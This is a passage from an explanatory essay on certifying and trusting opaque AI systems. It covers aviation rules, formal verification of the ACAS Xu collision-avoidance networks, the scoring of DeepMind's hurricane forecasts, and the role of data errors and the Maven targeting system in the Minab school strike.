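EASA also classifies systems by how much they leave to people. EASA (2026) described the levels to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September:

| Level | What the system does | Who decides and acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | The system has no link to any decision |
| 1A | Improves the information a person works with | The person |
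| 1B | Helps a person choose a decision or action | The person |
| 2A | Cooperates with a person by carrying out some tasks | The system can, but the person oversees it and can override it |
| 2B | Collaborates with a person on a shared goal | As in 2A |
| 3A | Runs an operation while a person safeguards it remotely | The system, though the person can step in |
| 3B | Runs an operation without supervision | The system |

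EASA says that at Level 2 the pilot or controller still has full oversight and remains accountable for the operation, as today. It acknowledges that it will have to reconsider who is accountable at Level 3.

The FAA puts more emphasis on the designer, holding that when automation takes over a task, responsibility for it moves from the operator to the system's designer. It also avoids calling AI a "copilot" because the word could obscure who is responsible. These positions are compatible, but they could lead to different judgements after an accident at Level 2. If a system selected and carried out a bad manoeuvre and the pilot had two seconds to override it, blaming the pilot would be as unfair as blaming the water utility's controller. EASA seems aware of this, since it told the Asia-Pacific authorities that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough and that the role must be workable.

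### European rules still in draft

EASA's concept papers aren't binding. In November 2025 the agency began turning them into rules with a proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, partly to apply the EU's AI Act to aviation. The amendment contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and does not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service. The proposal would also require organisations to define performance indicators and keep records that investigators can use.

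The consultation lasted three months, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). EASA planned to publish a second amendment in 2026 to connect these general requirements to the existing rules for particular parts of aviation. EASA's plan for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, from aircrew licensing to drones. EASA's September 2026 list of its recent work for the Asia-Pacific authorities did not include the second amendment.

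In June, EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue of the concept paper and took comments until 12 August. It covers Level 3 for the first time, along with systems that learn by trial and error and systems that reason from explicit knowledge. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the proposal would also let a system that makes flying safer overall qualify for an assurance level one step lower, except where a failure could be catastrophic. That would be a significant change from the 2024 paper, which ruled out any such reduction for AI components. The case for it is reasonable, but a system's overall safety benefit will be hard to measure before it has flown much.

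Manufacturers also need a detailed standard that both agencies accept. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, the industry bodies that write many aviation standards, has worked on AI since 2019. Its draft has two names, ED-324 and ARP6983. According to the slides in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the draft covers only networks that learn from labelled data and stay fixed in service, and for aircraft it goes no higher than level C. The first ballot produced about 1,800 comments. The committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

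The draft also leaves out human factors, which the committee is covering in a separate report. A manufacturer could therefore follow the new standard completely and still not know what information its system should give the pilot.

### The American approach

The FAA has started with individual products and expects to write broader rules later. It thinks its existing regulations, which require equipment to perform its intended function without unacceptable hazards, will probably be adequate for networks that do not change in service. But there is no agreed way to show that a network meets them, so the FAA settles the method with each company in a document called an issue paper.

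Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early example from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. Collins used a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computing. Collins chose this function because a mistake would do little harm. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and the software is at level D. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and the conditions it was built for, an account of the network's data and training, and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on what evidence would be acceptable.

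The FAA is uneasy about ED-324 because the draft concentrates on how developers build a network. The agency would rather have evidence about the finished product, including how closely its outputs match the expected ones, how large its errors are likely to be, how much its outputs change when its inputs change slightly, and whether the data cover all valid inputs.

Both kinds of evidence seem necessary. A carefully documented process can still produce a bad network, so somebody has to test the network itself. But good test results are not enough either, as the pneumonia models showed.

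Bezzecchi and colleagues worry that companies will have to certify the same network twice, which could make it too expensive to use. They recommend joint pilot projects and more use of the existing agreement under which the two agencies accept each other's findings.

### Collision avoidance with neural networks

Research on collision avoidance shows what other evidence about a finished network might look like. ACAS Xu is a system for drones that warns of nearby aircraft and advises a turn. It belongs to a family called ACAS X. The family's designers built a mathematical model of how aircraft move, assigned penalties to collisions and unnecessary manoeuvres, and had a computer work out the best advice for each situation, rather than writing the avoidance rules by hand.

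ACAS Xu chooses its advice from an enormous table. It describes a situation with seven numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, both aircraft's speeds, the time until they are no longer safely separated in height, and the previous advice. For each combination, the table gives a score to five options: "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. The system picks the option with the lowest score.

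The table of scores took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for many certified aircraft computers. Julian and colleagues showed in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016) that a neural network could learn to reproduce the scores using far less space. A later version used 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of separation. Each network has five inputs, six layers of 50 neurons, and 13,305 adjustable numbers. Together the 45 networks hold about 600,000 of these numbers and need less than 3 megabytes, about a thousandth of the table's size.

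Compression introduces small errors, and an error in the wrong place could keep a drone flying towards another aircraft. Testing can't rule this out, because the inputs are continuous and there are always untested points between the tested ones. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) therefore built Reluplex, a program that can prove statements about every input in a given range.

### How the proofs work

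Each neuron in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. So each neuron is in one of two states, and once the state of every neuron is fixed, the network reduces to linear arithmetic.

A toy network with two neurons shows how this helps. Let d be the distance to another aircraft in thousands of feet, and suppose the network raises an alert whenever this score is above zero:

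score = max(0, 4 − d) − max(0, d − 2)

We want to prove that it raises an alert at every distance up to 2,500 feet. In that range 4 − d is always positive, so the first neuron is always active. The second neuron is inactive up to 2,000 feet, so the score there is 4 − d, which is at least 2. Beyond 2,000 feet the second neuron is active and the score is 6 − 2d, which is at least 1. These two short calculations show that the score is above zero at all of the infinitely many distances in the range.

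An ACAS Xu network has 300 such neurons, and so up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, far too many to check one by one. Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property. It rules out large groups of combinations together and splits a neuron into its two cases only when necessary. If the search ends without finding a counterexample, the property holds for the whole range. Individual proofs took hours or days.

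Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. One required that "clear of conflict" never get the best score when another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards the drone. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks it applied to. It also proved that one network advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. Some searches ran out of time, and others found failures. For example, when the aircraft were well separated in height and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network being tested was supposed to repeat that advice or output "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input for which it did neither.

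### What a proof adds to an explanation

A post-hoc explanation of one ACAS Xu advisory might show that distance and direction mattered most. That could help an investigator, but it wouldn't show what the network would do if the other aircraft were 50 feet closer. A proof covers every case in its range, including that one. It also avoids the problem of faithfulness because it uses the network's actual weights instead of a simpler approximation.

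Such a proof partly answers the first section's objection to Kroll about single outputs. If the next encounter falls within a range the proof covers, the network will satisfy the property. But an operator can't learn from the proof why the network chose left over right, or whether left was better.

A proof's value also depends on the property it proves. The head-on proof covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with the drone flying at 980 feet per second or more and the other aircraft at 960 or more. They would close at 1,940 feet per second or more and, if they were at the same height, meet in less than a second. A strong turn changes the drone's heading by only three degrees per second. The property is true and desirable, but an alert that late would hardly help, and a certifier would want proofs about much earlier moments.

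These proofs also concern one piece of advice at a time. They don't show that a sequence of advice keeps two aircraft apart, which depends on how both respond, and they don't cover a sensor that reports the wrong distance. Rounding can also matter, since the aircraft's computer may not do the arithmetic exactly as the proof assumes.

The greatest obstacle is larger networks with less orderly inputs. Engineers can write "an aircraft is straight ahead" as a range of distances and angles, but nobody knows how to write "there is a runway in this picture" as a range of pixel values. For image networks, researchers can sometimes prove that slight changes to one picture won't change the network's answer, which is useful evidence of robustness but much weaker than a proof about every runway.

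### Is good performance enough?

ACAS Xu supports the argument for certifying systems on performance alone. The original table is hardly easier to read than the networks, since no human could inspect hundreds of millions of scores and see a reason for each. People can understand the model of aircraft motion and the penalties used to produce the table. If the networks reproduce the table's advice closely enough, and proofs cover the most dangerous situations, an explanation of their weights would add little. The Collins network also replaced an existing algorithm. A network that copies a known method is much easier to certify on performance, because engineers can compute the expected answer for any input.

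A landing camera has no such reference. Its developers have to rely on samples, and the 3/n rule limits the reliability that samples can demonstrate. Regulators expect a major failure of an airliner system to happen less than about once in 100,000 flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing would take around 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 airliners flying 3,000 hours each could collect in a year. For catastrophic failures the limit is one in a billion hours, so the test would need three billion hours, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

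Testing can't establish that level of safety for conventional software either, so certifiers rely heavily on requirements and reviewed code. A neural network's weights have neither. On this evidence, EASA is right to exclude networks from the two highest levels for now, however well they perform in trials.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, goes further, arguing in Halldale's article that black boxes are unsuitable for safety-critical aviation because people must be able to scrutinise a system after a failure and improve it. The point about failures is strong. Suppose a landing aid misreads a runway and its maker retrains the network. If investigators know that wet tarmac caused the error, they can test the new version on thousands of wet runways. Otherwise, the new version may fail somewhere else, and the airline would have to decide whether to keep flying with it.

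If certifiers applied the association's position to every system, though, they would exclude useful tools whose errors are easy to tolerate. A pilot can ignore a poor altitude recommendation, and the only loss is some fuel. It makes sense for certifiers to accept performance evidence for such tools, and to demand more understanding, or proofs about behaviour, as the possible harm increases.

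## Hurricane forecasts judged by their record

Hurricane forecasters find out within days whether they were right, whereas testing an airliner system to the required level of safety could take billions of hours. The US National Hurricane Center issues a forecast every six hours for each active storm in the Atlantic and eastern North Pacific, and later measures how far off each forecast was. In 2025 it began using AI models whose workings its forecasters cannot follow. One of them, from Google DeepMind, predicted the paths of that year's Atlantic storms more accurately than the Center's official forecasts at most lead times. The Center accepted the model largely because of its results, without having a rationale for any single forecast.

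### Equations and learned patterns

A traditional forecast model starts from the current state of the atmosphere and solves the physical equations that govern it, which takes a supercomputer. A learned model also starts from the current state but applies patterns it has extracted from past weather. Hogsett explains in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that most learned models train on reanalysis data, reconstructions of global weather over many decades.

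DeepMind trained its model on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms, according to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026). The model produces a 15-day forecast in less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips. This speed makes it practical to run an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same storm that shows the range of possible outcomes. DeepMind ran 50 forecasts at a time in 2025 and up to 1,000 in 2026.

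The model forecasts global weather along with the storm, so a forecaster can see what weather pattern it predicts, but not why it predicts that pattern. Its developers cannot fully explain its accuracy either. A hurricane's strength depends on fine details around its core, and specialists had thought that predicting strength required a very fine grid. DeepMind's model needs data only every 28 kilometres, and the company calls its success at that resolution "an open research question".

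The Center helped DeepMind develop the model and tested it before using it for operational decisions. Forecasters began consulting it alongside their other models as the 2025 season went on. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), the Center's review of that season, notes that some AI models were not reliably available in time for forecasters to use. DeepMind's was unavailable for the first two Atlantic storms.

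### How the Center scores a forecast

Each official forecast gives the storm's position and maximum wind speed at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. After the season, the Center compares these with its best reconstruction of what the storm did. The track error is the distance between the forecast position and the actual one, in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres each). In the Atlantic in 2025, the average official track error grew from 20 nautical miles at 12 hours to 162 at 120 hours.

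Some storms are easier to predict than others, so the Center also compares each forecast with a baseline. For tracks, this is a simple model called CLIPER5, which uses the storm's current motion and the habits of past storms but no information about the current atmosphere. The Center treats its accuracy as "no skill" and calculates:

Skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

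At 48 hours, the official error was 53.4 nautical miles and the baseline error was 190.6. The skill was therefore 100 × (190.6 − 53.4) / 190.6, or 72%. A forecast with the same error as the baseline scores zero, and one with a larger error scores below zero.

Comparing the Center's errors with the baseline's can change how a whole season is judged. In 2025 the Center's skill in predicting the strength of Atlantic storms 48 hours ahead rose slightly, from 39.4% to 40.7%, even though its errors were 37% higher than in the previous five years. The baseline's errors rose by 40%, because the storms were unusually hard to predict.

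When the Center compares models, it uses only the cases that all of them forecast. Otherwise a model could look more accurate simply because it was unavailable during a difficult storm.

### What happened in 2025

These are the average Atlantic track errors, rounded to the nearest nautical mile. The official figures differ slightly from those above because the comparison leaves out cases where some models produced no forecast.

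| Forecast | 12 h | 24 h | 36 h | 48 h | 60 h | 72 h | 96 h | 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 20 | 31 | 42 | 49 | 62 | 81 | 114 | 169 |
| DeepMind (ensemble average) | 20 | 26 | 35 | 41 | 51 | 67 | 112 | 173 |
| HCCA (weighted blend of models) | 21 | 31 | 43 | 53 | 66 | 87 | 118 | 162 |
| European physics-based model | 22 | 38 | 53 | 65 | 84 | 103 | 126 | 175 |
| American physics-based model (GFS) | 27 | 46 | 64 | 79 | 97 | 129 | 221 | 362 |
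| No-skill baseline | 41 | 89 | 142 | 191 | 242 | 294 | 377 | 429 |
| Number of forecasts | 193 | 170 | 155 | 135 | 117 | 103 | 78 | 59 |

Cangialosi and colleagues write that DeepMind's model "slightly outperformed" the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours. "Slightly" understates the difference in error, since the model's errors were 15% to 18% smaller between 24 and 72 hours. It better describes the difference in skill, which was only about four or five percentage points. The official forecast did slightly better at 120 hours, but 59 forecasts are too few to draw much of a conclusion from that.

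Press accounts were more enthusiastic. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), from a Miami television station, reports that AI beat the official forecast "across nearly every forecast period". This is true of DeepMind's Atlantic track forecasts, although the lead was only 0.8 nautical miles at 12 hours and 2.2 at 96. The article also reports that DeepMind beat the official forecasts of storm intensity at most ranges, but in the Center's comparison, DeepMind had the smaller intensity error at only three of the eight ranges in the Atlantic and none in the eastern Pacific.

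In 2025, Google DeepMind's model was nine to twelve hours ahead of the official forecast, less than the extra day Google says it gives forecasters. Its 48-hour error roughly matched the official error at 36 hours, and its 72-hour error matched the official error at about 63 hours. Google based its claim on tests against other models on storms from 2023 and 2024, in which its three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

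The Center has also oversold its own work. In the Q&A, Hogsett says that the official forecast is more skilful than any individual model, which was not true of track forecasts in 2025. But the Center published the figures that contradict this, so anyone can check. Few of the hospitals and banks in earlier sections have given outsiders the means to check their claims.

DeepMind's model became famous for its forecasts of Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025 as a Category 5 storm (the strongest class). Michigan Public's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025) reports that the model correctly predicted the path and intensity while other models disagreed. Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* reports that DeepMind's track forecasts for Melissa were about as good as the official ones or slightly better, but that the official intensity forecasts beat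 every model up to 96 hours ahead. Five days before landfall, when Melissa was a weak tropical storm, the Center predicted that it would reach Category 4. But the forecasters could see DeepMind's output as they worked, so nobody can say how well they would have done without it.

### An AI model that missed the intensity

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs the leading physics-based global model and also has an AI model. In 2025, the AI model predicted hurricane tracks better than the physics-based one but showed no skill in predicting intensity. Local 10 attributes this largely to the AI model's training data. Reanalysis data is too coarse to capture a hurricane's core, so a model trained on it tends to forecast that storms will weaken too quickly. DeepMind avoided this problem by adding the recorded wind speeds of past hurricanes to its model's training data.

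Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) write in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* that AI models persistently tend to underestimate storms. The correction that the European Centre introduced in August cut its AI model's intensity error by a factor of three in tests on 2025 storms, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). So far it applies only to the model's single forecast, not to the ensembles that forecasters find more useful.

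A good record therefore justifies trust only in the quantity that was scored. A forecaster who trusted this model's wind speeds because its tracks were excellent could have told a coastal town to expect a much weaker hurricane than the one that arrived. One season of scores exposed the fault without anyone examining the network's weights. The difference in training data then gave developers a good idea of where to look for the cause.

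### The 2026 season

DeepMind's lead on tracks grew in 2026. By 6 September, its five-day errors were as much as 30% smaller than the official ones across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Its intensity forecasts were about as good as the official ones, while HCCA, the weighted blend in the table, did best. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that DeepMind was still ahead on tracks in mid-October. These figures are preliminary, and the Center's review of the full 2026 season will probably not come until spring, since its 2025 review was published the following March.

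Even then, the Atlantic figures will cover few storms. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) lists ten named Atlantic storms, only one of which, Isaias, became a hurricane. *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026) reports 20 named storms and ten hurricanes in the eastern Pacific. Much of the evidence from 2026 therefore comes from the eastern Pacific, where DeepMind had already done especially well at long range.

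DeepMind's model still forecast Isaias very well. Conventional models initially predicted a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's predicted one towards the western Florida Panhandle, where Isaias came ashore on 9 October. HurriLab, a weather technology company, found that three days ahead, DeepMind's model had predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. The main physics-based ensembles predicted landfall too far west and at least a day too late, which could have left people on the Panhandle unprepared.

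The people evaluating the model have ties to it. Hogsett, who led the Center's adoption of AI models, founded HurriLab in June. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, compiles the 2026 figures. Both co-wrote DeepMind's *Nature* paper on the model, along with Cangialosi and Martinez, who wrote the Center's 2025 review. These ties don't make the scores wrong, and the Center had no obvious reason to rank an outside model above its own forecasts. But it would be better if people with no part in the model's development repeated the comparison. That became easier in August, when Google released the code and trained models.

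### What forecasters still decide

Forecasters at the Center compare DeepMind's model with other models and observations, write the official forecast, and decide when to issue watches and warnings. Watches usually come about 48 hours before dangerous conditions arrive, and warnings about 36 hours before. Google refers people to official agencies for watches and warnings, which the model does not issue.

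Two days before Isaias struck, the official track still lay west of DeepMind's. EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026) reports that the National Hurricane Center nevertheless issued coastal watches because some models predicted a faster, stronger storm farther east. The forecasters could act without deciding that DeepMind was right, because the danger it predicted was plausible and waiting could cause harm.

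Forecasters also try to avoid sudden changes, because officials cannot order and cancel an evacuation every six hours. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts had much smaller average track errors than the official ones, but they shifted erratically. The official forecast moved steadily east, and Franklin thought it settled on the right track for Hawaii sooner. Average error does not measure this difference, so an agency that chose forecasts by it alone could make evacuations harder to plan.

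The National Hurricane Center publishes a written discussion with its forecasts. On 24 August 2026, it wrote that high pressure over the southwestern United States was steering Tropical Storm Iselle northwest, and that the storm would turn as the high pressure area expanded. It added that the official track lay closest to HCCA and to DeepMind's model. Other meteorologists can check the physical argument against observations and see which models support the forecast.

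The physical argument explains why a storm might turn, but it may not be why DeepMind's model predicted the turn. This is the faithfulness problem again, in a milder form. The discussion does not present the high-pressure system as the model's reason, and if the model has been the most accurate, that is a good reason for a forecaster to give.

Under the Government Performance and Results Act, the Center also has annual targets for the track and intensity errors of its 48-hour Atlantic forecasts. In 2025 it narrowly missed the track target, with an error of 53.4 nautical miles against a target of 52, and missed the intensity target, with an error of 13.7 knots against a target of 10. These targets apply to the official forecast, whatever models the forecasters used, so the Center is accountable for a miss even if they relied on Google's model.

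The Center uses its past errors to draw the "cone" on its public maps, which shows where the storm's centre will probably go. It draws a circle around each forecast position, large enough to contain two-thirds of its errors from the previous five years. In the Atlantic in 2026, the radius was 62 nautical miles for forecasts 48 hours ahead and 200 for those 120 hours ahead. Someone deciding whether to leave home can use the cone without knowing how any of the models work.

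### Why forecasters still want reasons

Hogsett lists the need to "constantly understand why the model generated the result" as a disadvantage of AI, and says researchers are working on it. In Meszaros (2026), *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy says not knowing why the model is right makes meteorologists "a little uncomfortable".

They have a practical reason for this discomfort, since a forecaster, like the water utility's controller, has to judge the case at hand and not the average one. Disagreement between models is a useful warning sign, but it does not show which model is wrong. The majority can be wrong, as most of the conventional models were during Isaias.

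In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2024) tested whether Pangu-Weather, a Chinese learned model, follows physical laws by giving it artificial situations unlike anything in its training data. It responded much as physical theory predicts. For example, areas of low pressure grew into hurricanes if they started out strong enough, but not if the researchers removed all moisture from the air. This is better evidence that the model follows physical laws than a good score on ordinary weather, because a model that had only memorised past storms would probably have failed.

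AI forecasts of unprecedented storms are more worrying. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained the FourCastNet model after removing every storm of Category 3 or above from its training data. Its general weather forecasts were as good as before, but it could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms. When the researchers removed only one ocean's strong storms from the data, the model retained some skill there, apparently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

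So a model may cope with a storm that is new to one region but not with one stronger than any in its training data. An ordinary test would not reveal this weakness, since the retrained model did well on everyday weather. Melissa offers some reassurance about DeepMind's model, because the storm tied the Atlantic record for wind speed at landfall. However, the model's training data included other Category 5 storms, so Melissa did not show how it would handle a storm of unprecedented strength. The experiments used older models, so DeepMind's might do better or worse.

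### When a record can replace a reason

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that proven reliability can justify using a system nobody can explain. London rejects the view that an expert system, or the expert relying on it, must be able to justify a recommendation from causal knowledge of the field, on the grounds that medicine often lacks such knowledge. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still do not fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories have also led doctors to use treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. Where causal knowledge is this patchy, London thinks evidence that something works can matter more than an explanation of how. But institutions should use a system only for the specific task they have tested it on.

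The argument was about medicine, and hurricanes are in one way a harder test of it, because meteorologists know the equations that govern the atmosphere. Yet in 2025 the American physics-based model's five-day track error was more than twice that of DeepMind's model. Sound theory did not guarantee a good forecast, because the physics-based model still had to start from incomplete observations and solve the equations approximately.

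*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretability against the view that accuracy should come first. It points out that the benefits of medical AI depend on how doctors and patients interpret its outputs, so a more accurate system may not do more good. This matters for hurricanes too, because an accurate forecast doesn't help people who ignore it. But the Center's forecasters interpret the output for the public, and they have taken up DeepMind's model quickly despite their discomfort.

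London's argument works well for hurricane tracks because the evidence is unusually good. In 2025 the Center made 240 forecasts for the Atlantic and 298 for the eastern Pacific, and satellites and aircraft showed within days where each storm had gone. Successive forecasts for one storm share many of the same errors, so the number of independent tests is closer to 31, the number of named storms in the two oceans. Still, the model's lead on tracks has lasted through most of a second season.

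Forecasters can also measure the model's errors directly, because neither the forecast nor an evacuation changes a hurricane's path. By contrast, intensive care made asthma look harmless in the pneumonia data, and a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The hurricane record is therefore much more trustworthy than one from a hospital or a bank, and this may matter more than the number of cases.

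A forecasting record can go out of date when the developer changes the system. In September 2025, DeepMind updated the part of its system that tracks storms, and in October it introduced a new version of the model. Some of the evidence from that season therefore concerns versions that forecasters no longer use. Running a new version on past storms helps show how well it forecasts, provided those storms were not in its training data.

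Finally, the Center can compare DeepMind's model with models that work differently. They are not completely independent, because DeepMind's model takes its starting conditions from the European physics-based system and was trained on reanalysis data that such systems helped produce. Retiring the physics-based models would deprive forecasters of their best check on the AI models and of a source of the data those models need. It will still be tempting, because NOAA, the Center's parent agency, estimates that the AI version of its global model needs only 0.3% of the computing resources of the physics-based version.

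## Military targeting and the strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a US missile strike destroyed a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Maven, a targeting system that uses AI. Later reporting points mainly to an old database entry that nobody had corrected as the cause of the strike on the school, although many people had suspected that AI picked the target. Armed forces lack the record of accuracy that lets hurricane forecasters trust a model they cannot explain. They rarely publish their errors, and they may never discover some of them because they often cannot visit the places they bomb.

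### The morning of the strike

The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) pieces together the morning of the strike from satellite images, video and interviews. The school stood inside the same outer wall as a base of the Revolutionary Guard, an Iranian military force. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, and when the news reached Minab, teachers phoned parents to ask them to collect their children. At 10:15, state media announced that schools across the country were closing. Some children were still waiting for their parents when the strike hit, at about 10:45 according to the provincial governor (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

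Early reports gave a death toll of at least 175, Iranian state media later settled on 168, and Amnesty International gives 156. Airwars, a London group that tracks harm to civilians, probably has the most careful count. It identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168.

President Trump blamed Iran for the strike. Within two weeks, officials familiar with the US military's preliminary findings told The Intercept (2026) that American forces had carried it out and that it was a "targeting error".

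### An old entry in the target database

The school building had once been part of the base. The most detailed account of what went wrong comes from a Bloomberg investigation. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises it for a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration. By 2017, walls and separate entrances apparently cut the school off from the base. A satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, but American databases still listed the site as military.

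One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report, explains that this tool had no link to MIDB, the official database staff use to develop targets. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years late, and in 2020 Congress's audit office pointed out long-standing deficiencies. Staff reviewed the building several times after the analyst's note, but nobody changed the entry.

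The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the playground was already visible from space, so the imagery's age may be only part of the explanation. Someone who expects to see a naval facility, and has no earlier picture for comparison, may not notice a playground.

Several human checks should have caught the mistake. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual process for a target chosen well in advance. Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, keeps a target list built up over decades, which military lawyers examine. In the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers look at the target again, and if they notice something odd, they can ask for computer vision software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel. Nobody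 has said publicly whether they asked for this at Minab. Commanders can also order "target vetting", which checks the intelligence behind a target. This step is optional, though a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command has not disclosed whether anyone ordered it.

The Pentagon also keeps "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and mosques. Wes Bryant, who worked in the office that updated them, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date. Updates stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Pentagon cut its civilian-harm staff by roughly 90%, and Central Command's own team went from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

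### What Maven does

Maven began as a Pentagon project to detect objects in drone footage with computer vision. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines such detections with radar, intercepted communications and intelligence reports on one screen. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how a user can select an AI-detected target, compare available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, then order the attack and watch the result. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes the Pentagon's chief AI officer as saying that Maven also generated plans of attack in Iran, including which munitions to use.

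Maven's computer vision identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon figures first published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The software may have improved since. These figures are more relevant to finding a camouflaged tank than to the school strike, because the school's location was never in doubt and the mistake was about what the building was for.

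Accounts of the role of large language models conflict. Maven included Anthropic's model Claude, and The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News, for *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, that Claude was used extensively but did not draw up target lists. Albergotti describes a more modest role, scanning and summarising documents. Anthropic has an obvious interest in people believing the source's account, but nobody has published evidence that Claude or any other model proposed the school as a target. Central Command declined to comment on whether AI had a role.

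### People, data or AI?

In March, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti that humans were to blame. They said analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, which appeared even in Iranian business listings. On this account, AI would probably have avoided the error because it can search far more information than a team of analysts can.

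In September, Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's unpublished review. Officials involved in the review described three failures that made each other worse: outdated intelligence, the cuts to civilian-harm staff, and overreliance on AI under time pressure. Staff used Maven to build and check target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some at Central Command reportedly expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blamed AI, goes well beyond the article's findings.

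The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. AI did not create the false entry, so the officials in March were right about where the error started. But a fast system can also leave people less time to find an error. The March sources spoke before the investigation had finished, and the September account is third-hand, so neither establishes how much that lost time mattered.

In September, a UN fact-finding mission also reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack (quoted in Anzalone 2026, *UN Report*). The mission rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had gone astray. It found that US forces had aimed at the building without checking thoroughly enough to learn that it was a school, and described this failure as "beyond mere negligence". This is a finding of recklessness, so it does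 not mean that anyone knew the building was full of children. It also doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI system proposed the target, because the failure to verify would be the same.

The Pentagon could resolve much of this by publishing its review. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) reported that the review had been nearly finished for months when, in October, advisers to Hegseth told staff it would not be released until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest. A month after the election, there was still no sign of its release. By comparison, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul and to explain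 how it had happened.

### What a rationale would have changed

Suppose Maven had recommended the building as a target because the target database listed it as a naval facility and it stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound. A faithful explanation would have given those reasons and still been wrong about the building. An officer who checked would have found the same database entry, and the strike would probably have gone ahead.

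An opaque model is a different problem from an opaque chain of data, in which every step may be simple but the person at the end cannot see where a fact came from, how old it is or who last checked it. The known failures at Minab were mostly in the chain of data. Finding them required connecting the analyst's 2019 note to the target database, not examining a neural network.

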